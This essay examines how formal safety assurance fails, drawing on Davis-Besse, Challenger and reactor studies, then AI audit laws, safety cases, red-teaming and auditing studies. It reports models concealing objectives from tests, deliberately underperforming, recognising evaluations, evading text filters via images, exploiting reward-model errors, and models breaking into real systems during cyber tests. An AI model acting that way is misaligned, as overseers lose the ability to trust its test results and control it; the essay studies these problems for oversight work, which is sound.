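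Under NRC guidance, staff would generally reject a change that added a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year or more, so the estimate was over five times the limit. For a seven-week delay, staff put the added risk at 1 in 200,000, ten times the limit in another NRC guide. Officials later defended these figures by saying the risk was temporary and they had allowed much higher risks at other plants.

Both inputs were weak. The 0.0027 came from FirstEnergy. To estimate the chance of a broken nozzle, NRC staff took crack growth and failure rates from an analysis done for FirstEnergy but did not account for inspections that might have found the cracks. This produced 0.034, which they lowered to 0.02 as a "best estimate". Nobody had calculated that number's margin of error, and when GAO's consultants interviewed about a dozen people involved, they found no shared understanding of where it came from.

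The estimate also left out corrosion. Reactor coolant contains boric acid, and NRC staff assumed that any leak would flash into steam and leave dry, harmless crystals. But French plants had already found corrosion from such leaks, and an industry institute had published tests showing how fast the acid could corrode steel. At Davis-Besse, an engineer had shown the NRC's resident inspector a photograph of rust streaks on the reactor lid. The inspector did not realise what they meant, and headquarters seems never to have consulted him.

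The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant, but officials believed they needed proof of a leak to issue it, which they could get only by shutting the plant for an inspection. FirstEnergy then offered to shut the plant down by 16 February. At a meeting on 28 November, the manager in charge asked whether staff could accept that date, and three people objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to operate until then. Nobody did, and the NRC accepted the offer. The second question made it harder to object, because a person can doubt that a plant is safe without being able to assert that it is unsafe.

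Davis-Besse ran without an accident until February. In March, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor lid. Acid had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining, which had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. Experts disagreed about how close it was to bursting. An NRC memo concluded that the lining would have held for at least another year, but in one of two later laboratory tests a similar cavity burst below the reactor's normal operating pressure.

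GAO concluded that the NRC's process lacked credibility and its estimate understated the risk. GAO could not judge whether the decision itself was reasonable, because the NRC had kept too few records. The NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft did not give a balanced perspective.

Expert judgment was only partly better than the numbers in this case. One official who favoured a shutdown thought the data were too thin to rule out a broken nozzle, which was a sound reason for caution. But nobody at the NRC anticipated the cavity, and the calculation omitted it because of the experts' shared belief about dry crystals.

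### Challenger: engineers who could not quantify their concern

Before each Space Shuttle launch, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and NASA reviewed the certificates at successively higher levels. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that NASA followed this procedure for Challenger, but the certificates did not mention a known problem with the O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. NASA classed the O-rings as parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 it had formally restricted launches because of damage to the seals, but the booster project manager had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The senior managers responsible for the launch did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

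Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew the problem well. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months before the launch that it could kill people, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. On the eve of the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest seal on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). The engineers feared that seals stiffened by the cold would close the joints too slowly, and they advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

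NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he could not. He had been trying since October to get data on how well the seals sprang back, and he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". The flight record was ambiguous because hot gas had left the most soot behind the seals on the coldest flight, but some had also got past them at 75°F.

One NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice not to launch, but said he would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately. One of them told the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried to prove that the motor would not work.

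The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out during Boisjoly's testimony that no one could have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held on the day. The engineers had claimed that cold made failure more likely, and a claim about likelihood could not meet a demand for certainty.

NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, reasonably complained that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit the night before a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. Organisations set criteria in advance partly to prevent improvised decisions. But the existing criteria had no temperature limit for the joint, so meeting them was no evidence that the seals would work in the cold.

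Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission concluded that the decision to launch was flawed and that the people who made it would probably have decided otherwise if they had known all the facts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later put more emphasis on "normalization of deviance", in which damage to the seals came to seem acceptable because it had not yet caused a disaster. Her explanation fits Mulloy's behaviour, since he heard the engineers' full case and still favoured launching. Better communication with senior managers might have stopped the launch, but it would not have changed how he and his colleagues interpreted the damage.

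### The Reactor Safety Study: a formal analysis ahead of its regulator

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineering professor, led a team of more than 50 people. They mapped how individual failures could together melt a reactor core, estimated how likely each failure was, and combined the probabilities. According to the NRC's press release, a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident.

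The study also ranked the ways an accident could start and found that small leaks and human error were important contributors to the risk. Until then, much safety work had concentrated on large breaks that drain a reactor's coolant quickly, according to *WASH-1400*, a history published by the NRC (Bartel, 2016).

The best evidence that this differed from prevailing opinion is the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). It was published six months before the accident at Three Mile Island, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. It found that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected the importance of small leaks and human error. Robert Budnitz later recalled that the study was the first to show that small leaks mattered much more than people had thought.

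The study was therefore ahead of official priorities on small leaks and partly ahead on operator error. But Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by its conclusion that accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. They also did not survey engineers, some of whom may already have shared the study's concerns.

The review criticised the study's absolute numbers much more strongly. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated", partly because data were scarce and the study could not properly quantify common-cause failures. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a more favourable assessment, argued that the study had probably overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, but it also judged the error range too narrow by a factor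 of 13.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and declared the overall risk estimate unreliable, as its chairman told Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It still told staff to use the parts of the study that were based on adequate data.

Ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed, and operators shut off pumps that the core needed. Part of the core melted, although people outside the plant received no significant dose of radiation.

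The study had identified small leaks as a route to core damage but had not predicted this sequence of events. As Bartel explains, it had analysed another manufacturer's reactor and had not covered the possibility that operators might misread an instrument and turn off the pumps. Operating experience gave a more specific warning in 1977, when operator errors nearly caused a serious accident at Davis-Besse, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. GAO's consultants argued that the NRC could have prevented the later accident by analysing those errors promptly and telling other plants about them.

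### Where the fault lay

An organisation can go wrong in the number it calculates, in how far its reviewers depend on the people they check, or in the rule it uses to decide. The four cases combine these faults differently:

| Case | Number | Reviewer's independence | Rule for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Not the main fault, as the analysis was unfinished | QinetiQ was misled by BAE's account | Sign-off went ahead with hazards still open |
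| Davis-Besse | Omitted corrosion and had no margin of error | NRC took inputs from the plant's owner | Officials wanted proof of a leak |
| Challenger | Engineers lacked data to produce one | NASA was separate from Thiokol but resisted its warning | Engineers had to prove danger |
| Reactor Safety Study | Error range was too narrow | Peer review was inadequate | Official priorities did not follow the study's ranking |

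The decision rule was at fault in all four cases. At Davis-Besse, even the flawed estimate exceeded the NRC's limits, so a manager who treated those limits as binding would have shut down the plant. A better estimate might not have changed the decision, because the guidance did not specify how much weight to give it. The reviewer's lack of independence mattered most in the Nimrod case.

In the Challenger and Davis-Besse cases, the outcome depended on which decision was the default when the evidence was inconclusive. AI developers also have to choose a default. Yang's tests of a rule layer and several judge models detected no significant correlation between them, but did not establish independence. With that result, a release would go ahead if the red team had to prove that the layers fail together, but not if the developer had to prove that they don't.

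### The decisions nobody investigates

These cases can show how formal assurance fails but not how often, because a safety check that prevents an accident rarely leads to an inquiry. The Reactor Safety Study traced the largest share of the core-melt risk in one type of reactor to a problem with a check valve, which lets fluid flow in only one direction. Lewis and colleagues mention in passing that the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978, but nobody can know whether that prevented a disaster.

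NRC officials said in their defence that they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. GAO examined one of them in depth. The others may all have been sound, or some may have been poor but happened to do no harm.

Accident reports also give a distorted picture of expert warnings. Suppose engineers object to 100 of 1,500 decisions. Two of those 100 lead to accidents, as does one of the other 1,400. Inquiries would find that managers had ignored a warning before two of the three accidents, even though no accident followed 98 of the 100 warnings. The warnings would still be valuable, because an accident would be 28 times as likely after an objection as without one. But an organisation could learn this only by recording every objection, including those that no accident followed.

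### How AI safeguards differ

The physical systems in these cases changed slowly. The corrosion at Davis-Besse probably developed over several years, and Thiokol's engineers could study seals from about two dozen missions. An AI developer can replace a model, a prompt or a set of rules in a day. A vendor can also switch models with little sign to the customer, as one did during Yang's tests. An audit score may therefore describe a system that no longer exists. Tacit judgment can go out of date too, since an engineer who has learned how two layers interact may have to relearn this after an update.

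Software is also much easier to test. Boisjoly waited months for data on the seals, but a red team can often run thousands of cases against a copy of the safeguards. A lack of data is therefore a reason to postpone the decision and collect some. Rare failures are still hard to measure, though, and each fix may require another round of tests.

Attackers look for requests that AI safeguards miss, a problem that does not arise when inspecting steel. Shared models also spread faults faster. A flawed update to a judge model can affect every system that relies on it on the same day, whereas the cavity at Davis-Besse endangered one plant.

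Investigators may also have less evidence after an AI incident than after a reactor failure. Poor records kept GAO from judging the NRC's decision, but investigators could still examine the damaged reactor lid to see what had gone wrong. They can reconstruct an AI failure only if the developer has kept the exact model versions, prompts, rules and logs.

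## What AI companies, auditors and regulators now check

None of the main rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) explicitly requires a developer to measure how often its safeguards fail together. The rules call for risk assessments, written policies and, in the European Union, outside evaluators. Where they require independence, they require it only of the evaluator. New York City's older law on hiring software is much narrower, but it has been in force long enough to show how an AI audit requirement works in practice.

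| Rule | Independence required | Evidence accepted | Who pays | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The evaluator's, with two exceptions | Test results, a justification of the risk and external reports | The developer supplies the evaluator's access and resources | A summary where needed, while regulators get the full report |
| California's SB 53 | None | The developer's own framework and risk assessments | The developer, if it hires an evaluator | The framework and a report on each new model |
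| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | The developer's own safety plan and reports | Charges on large developers fund state oversight | The plan and a report on each new model |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The auditor's | A yearly bias audit | Usually the employer or the software vendor | A summary of the audit |

### Europe requires outside evaluators, with exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They can comply by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI.

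Companies that sign the code must test their own models and also have independent external evaluators test them. An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the company for money, operations or management and is free to reach its own conclusions. Where appropriate, the company must give evaluators access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, which makes it harder for the company to tune a safeguard to the test.

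A company is exempt from using an outside evaluator if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already accepted. It is also exempt if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the code does not specify how much to allow.

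The company chooses the evaluator and supplies its resources, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on financial dependence. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared audit regimes in nine industries. They expect auditors chosen by the audited company to be lenient to get rehired, and they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations that need deep access to a model. Their study describes how the regimes are organised but does not measure which work best.

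The code requires companies to test whether their safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got round them and how likely their effectiveness is to change. It does not require them to test whether two safeguards miss the same attacks. Regulators could still press for this, because the depth of testing must match how far the company relies on its safeguards to make the risk acceptable. Companies must also keep a description of how the software components around the model feed into one another, which an auditor looking for active entanglement would want. They must give this description to the EU's AI Office on request.

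The company's main submission is a Model Report, which must justify why the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must update the report if one of those conditions occurs or if the model or its use changes materially, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. These updates are a sensible defence against relying on an audit of a system that has since changed.

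The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can help a regulator understand a test, but they are far too few to check a miss rate. The AI Office can ask for more. The public gets only a summary, and only when publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### California and New York left out the audit

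California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, does not require outside audits. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier version that would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Those audits would have checked only whether developers followed their own safety protocols.

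California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state government summaries of certain risk assessments, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer must also publish a report that covers its risk assessments and the role of any third-party evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer that used no evaluators can comply by reporting that it used none.

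The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law sets no minimum for what a framework must promise. A company could state that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and it could drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. The criticism is fair, although publication lets outsiders see when a company drops a commitment.

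New York's RAISE Act, as first signed in December 2025, required a yearly independent audit with a published summary, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final law omits the third-party audit. The law still requires safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours.

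The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services with power to make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Charges on large developers will help pay for oversight. With this kind of public funding, the people who check a company do not depend on it to rehire them, but the office will need enough skilled staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI.

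Many safety architectures will fall outside the New York law, which covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A bank that combined a human review queue with an agent and two judge models, all three built on bought models, would have no duties under the Act, although the bank decides how those layers depend on one another.

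### What happened when a city required audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit before using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

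Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 13 notices telling applicants about a tool and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

This does not prove that the rest broke the law. The law covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided the law does not apply, or might be ignoring it. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty.

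The state comptroller then audited the city's enforcement and reported in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Anyone relying on the city's figure would have thought nearly all of these companies were complying, so the city's review had created false assurance.

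The frontier laws avoid part of this problem because a computing threshold leaves companies less room to decide that a law does not apply to them. The threshold does not prevent performative compliance, in which an organisation produces the documents that assessors expect without changing the system. One defence is to examine results as well as procedures, as *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes. Its assessors interview people at every stage, from managers to those the system affects, and grade both the development process and its results against a rubric.

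Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the method. They report early signs that it is usable and finds problems specific to each system. They say larger and longer studies are needed, and do not claim to show that a better process causes better results. Organizations could end up filling in the rubric as a formality, and two pilots run by its designers are a weak test of whether that would happen.

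### What an assurance level tells a reader

Brundage and colleagues propose a way to show readers how much an audit has left unchecked. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion:

| Level | Access and work | What the auditor still assumes | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months of tests through a software interface, plus some internal information | The company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
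| 2: moderate | Months of work with partial access to the model's internals, staff interviews and repeats of some company tests | The sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years with full access and authority to examine any decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
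| 4: very high | Continuous checks by separate teams, with unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Nobody has a completely new way of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the peak of existing practice. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon.

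Stating the untested assumptions is the most useful part of the scheme. A typical level 1 conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation through the interface found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A reader can see from this that the auditor had three weeks and looked for one kind of harm.

But the level could mislead, because it measures confidence in the audit, not the company's safety. An auditor could conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. If the company then advertised a "level 3 audit" without the conclusion, many customers would probably take it as praise.

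The levels include requirements for the auditor's independence. At level 1, auditors make standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. Level 2 adds limits on how much an auditor may depend on one client, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. From level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

Brundage and colleagues say little about whether the safeguards are independent of one another. Level 1 already lets auditors switch some safety classifiers on and off, so they could run the layers separately and together on the same harmful cases and count the cases that more than one layer misses. This test is not among the methods listed for any level. Brundage and colleagues warn that safe components can form an unsafe system, and at level 4 they want verification teams with no shared dependencies, but that requirement applies to the auditors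 and not to the layers they examine.

### Auditors and safety cases inside the company

An outside auditor may never learn that one engineer wrote the prompts for every judge model, but an internal auditor could find out by asking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and checks the models, the technical systems around them, and how the company makes decisions.

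Checks on models give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities but go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears roughly every 110 days, so about three would be released between yearly audits. Findings about logging, access controls and oversight stay current longer. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different subjects on different schedules. They also suggest a mixed team in which an in-house head of audit works with outside specialists and limits who sees the most sensitive information.

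The company pays for all of this, and the findings go to its board. The EU code requires companies to make someone responsible for giving the board or an equivalent body assurance about risk management, but lets them decide how. An internal audit team could do this. It would have better access than most outsiders but less independence, particularly in a fast-moving company whose founders still run it. Gomez and colleagues analyse the options but do not report a trial at an AI developer.

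A developer could also write a safety case, the kind of structured argument that BAE prepared for the Nimrod, and require reviewers to approve it before staff start using a model and again before release. A safety case has an advantage over a score because its authors have to write down their reasoning. If the argument depends on a monitor and a judge failing independently, a reviewer can find that premise and ask for the joint miss rate. This works only if reviewers check the argument, as the Nimrod case showed.

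### What a percentage for a written policy can show

Twelve AI companies have published frameworks that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

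"Assurance processes" were the weakest of the measures for treating risks, with a median of 6%. In the study, this term means ways of showing that a model is safe against loss of control, such as evidence that it cannot carry out harmful tasks by itself.

The study graded auditing separately, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Commitments to outside review were more common, but Anthropic's yearly reviews covered only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures had worked. No company promised to let external evaluators write their findings without interference.

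These percentages measure companies' written commitments. The researchers did not test any safeguards, and a company can do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its tests. A company can also earn credit for setting a risk threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

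An overall percentage also hides differences between scores in each area. Both xAI and NVIDIA scored 16%, but xAI got 22% for identifying risks and 5% for treating them, while NVIDIA got 14% for each. Rankings depend heavily on what the assessor counts. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which considers a broader range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

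The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42, the third-placed company, write its framework. They disclose this and publish a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 grades, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they graded, so its score of 34% applies only to the old version.

The scores are still useful for finding missing commitments. A company that scores zero for internal audit can act on that finding, which does not depend on how the criteria are weighted. Stelling and colleagues also mark down phrases such as "may consider", because nobody can tell whether a company has broken such a promise. California's law may encourage this wording because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which makes precise commitments legally riskier than vague ones.

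### Can tests of behaviour support the claims?

Even an honest, well-funded evaluator may be unable to establish what regulators want to know. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governance rules increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. Most of the available evidence comes from observing how models behave in tests. But a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one, so passing the tests cannot prove that the objective is absent.

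Seth and Sankarapu call assurance "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the claim, though the claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests work well for narrower questions, such as whether a model has a particular capability or how biased its outputs are.

The argument is sound about proof, but tests can still change the estimated probability that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose that probability is 10%, and the tests would expose such an objective half the time. If the model passes, the probability falls to about 5%. Nobody knows, though, how often the tests would expose a model that was trying to hide its objective. If they almost never would, passing barely lowers the probability.

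The title also overstates what some laws demand. California accepts a published framework and summaries of risk assessments, which fall well short of proof that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish what satisfies a law from what an outsider can verify, and their criticism is about the second. They compared 21 laws, codes and other instruments on this basis, but checked only four against the original legal texts.

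One proposed remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. A developer would supply results from a probe that reads the model's internal activity, an experiment that alters internal components to see whether the behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. In one study cited in the proposal, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. An outside verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment and publish the result, even if it was a failure.

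Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that this could replace one fragile form of assurance with another, since a probe can give reproducible results without detecting what drives the model. They answer that agreement between independent lines of evidence is more convincing than any one of them. But all three lines of evidence come from the same model, and the same misleading internal signal could make them all wrong. Whether they fail independently has to be measured, as it does for two judge models.

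The best reply to the paper is that a developer may not need to know whether a model has hidden objectives. Under an approach called AI control, the developer assumes that the model might be hostile and designs safeguards to limit the harm it could do. Seth and Sankarapu respond that control addresses a different question, and that laws often concern the model itself. That is a reasonable point about the wording of laws, but the most important factor in deciding whether to deploy a system is how much harm could get past the safeguards.

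Control therefore relies more on the safety architecture. The safeguards have to stop a model that may know how they work and may search for actions that all of them miss. A joint miss rate measured on ordinary harmful requests would be weak evidence of how well they would do this, so the developer would need people or other models to attack all the layers at once.

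## What red-team judgment adds and how reliable it is

A red team can attack every layer of a safety architecture at once and follow up anything that looks odd, while a score reflects only what its designers thought to include. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team says it aims to go beyond safety benchmarks for models and imitate real attacks on complete systems.

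One of those products processed video. The team found that it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, and that this let an attacker reach internal resources. An auditor listing safeguards could easily leave FFmpeg out, because it is not a model, a monitor or a rule set. If several safeguards ran on the same server, an attacker might reach all of them through FFmpeg.

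Red teams can also notice when a test differs from real use. Microsoft's team found a model that tended to refuse dangerous requests when they were typed but was more likely to comply when the same text appeared in an image. A miss rate for typed requests would not reveal this. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement with the report was that such recognition might weaken the evidence from Anthropic's alignment tests.

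Some safeguards are documented but not in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. An auditor who read only the instructions would have wrongly concluded that the models had no internet access.

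Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed another set of transcripts, which contained the fourth case. Staff came across that set while assembling records that METR, an outside organization, had requested.

Examples like these show what outside scrutiny can find but not how much it misses. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed the practice and found that people still disagreed about what it involves. They warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

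### A safety case with one weak premise

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a model would need both stealth matching that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. DeepMind took Gemini's poor test results as evidence that it lacked at least one of these abilities.

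*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument from outside the company. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked the same ability, noticing that a task required a change to a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two gave weak evidence against it.

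DeepMind tested Gemini for two abilities, and its safety case fails only if Gemini has both, so the lack of each ability resembles a separate safety layer. But a model that deliberately did badly on tests would undermine both sets of results. Barrett and colleagues found no argument in the safety case that ruled this out.

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments for why a safety case does not justify its conclusion, including one about human oversight. DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, and that AI systems would get oversight at least as good. It therefore thought a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The safety case labels the supporting evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

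The comparison is weak in several ways. AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than people have time to check, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake. Human reviewers get tired, work under time pressure and tend to trust the machine. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. Models may also help write the monitors used to watch them.

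The Delegation Risk Framework's tables would assign a fairly low correlation to a model and a human reviewer because they are different kinds of layer. The counter-case gives specific reasons to expect more overlap that an auditor who only looked up the correlation would miss.

The reviewers also criticize DeepMind for testing only the model. Barrett and colleagues wrote their own description of the system in use, which has eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve actions. A model with little situational awareness of its own could get the information it needs from its instructions, its memory and the results its tools return.

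Some of the reviewers' evidence is weaker than they suggest. They define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, but one of their examples of severe harm under ordinary oversight is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code. The faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 does meet the definition. Both were accidents, so they show that a single bad change can get past ordinary controls, but not that a model could keep deliberate sabotage hidden.

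Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They first read the safety case and took notes separately, so that nobody's opinion would sway the others. Many of the concerns they later developed were already in these notes, and the more experienced readers spotted more of them. In the later structured analysis, the reviewers left some good points undeveloped, such as the observation that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody monitors it effectively. Two reviewers also tried weighing the evidence with formal probability comparisons. They found this useful for thinking but reported no figures, because the estimates were subjective and the tests overlapped.

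Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This counters a developer's bias towards its own argument, but people who look for gaps will nearly always find some. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a deployment decision or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-developed the review method they used and recommend. Their counter-cases don't predict that Gemini would cause harm, so later events could hardly prove them wrong.

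### METR accepts a conclusion but not the argument for it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Its main reasons are that the models probably lacked strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that safeguards were at least somewhat likely to prevent the worst outcomes.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld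 from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's conclusion alone doesn't show how much depends on a single reason. Suppose each of Anthropic's three reasons has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If only limited capability offers real protection, the chance of having no protection is close to 10%. Limited capability is also the reason most likely to stop being true, because developers work to make each new model more capable.

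METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in other reviews too. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because of limited capabilities. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the risk from July's models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which a grade of "low risk" would not show.

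These reviews also have limits. Jurkovic and colleagues described theirs as fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. It did redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

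Readers of that assessment have to trust METR's judgment without seeing most of the evidence behind it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to this dependence because nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. She also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An independence score has the advantage that anyone can repeat the arithmetic, though outsiders who can't see the measurements must trust those too.

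### How auditors did when the answer was known

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows how many problems the auditors missed. Researchers can find out by planting a problem in a model and asking auditors to look for it.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, which grade answers during training, by exploiting their supposed errors. For example, it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate even where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data found the objective. The fourth, which could use the model only through an ordinary interface, did not.

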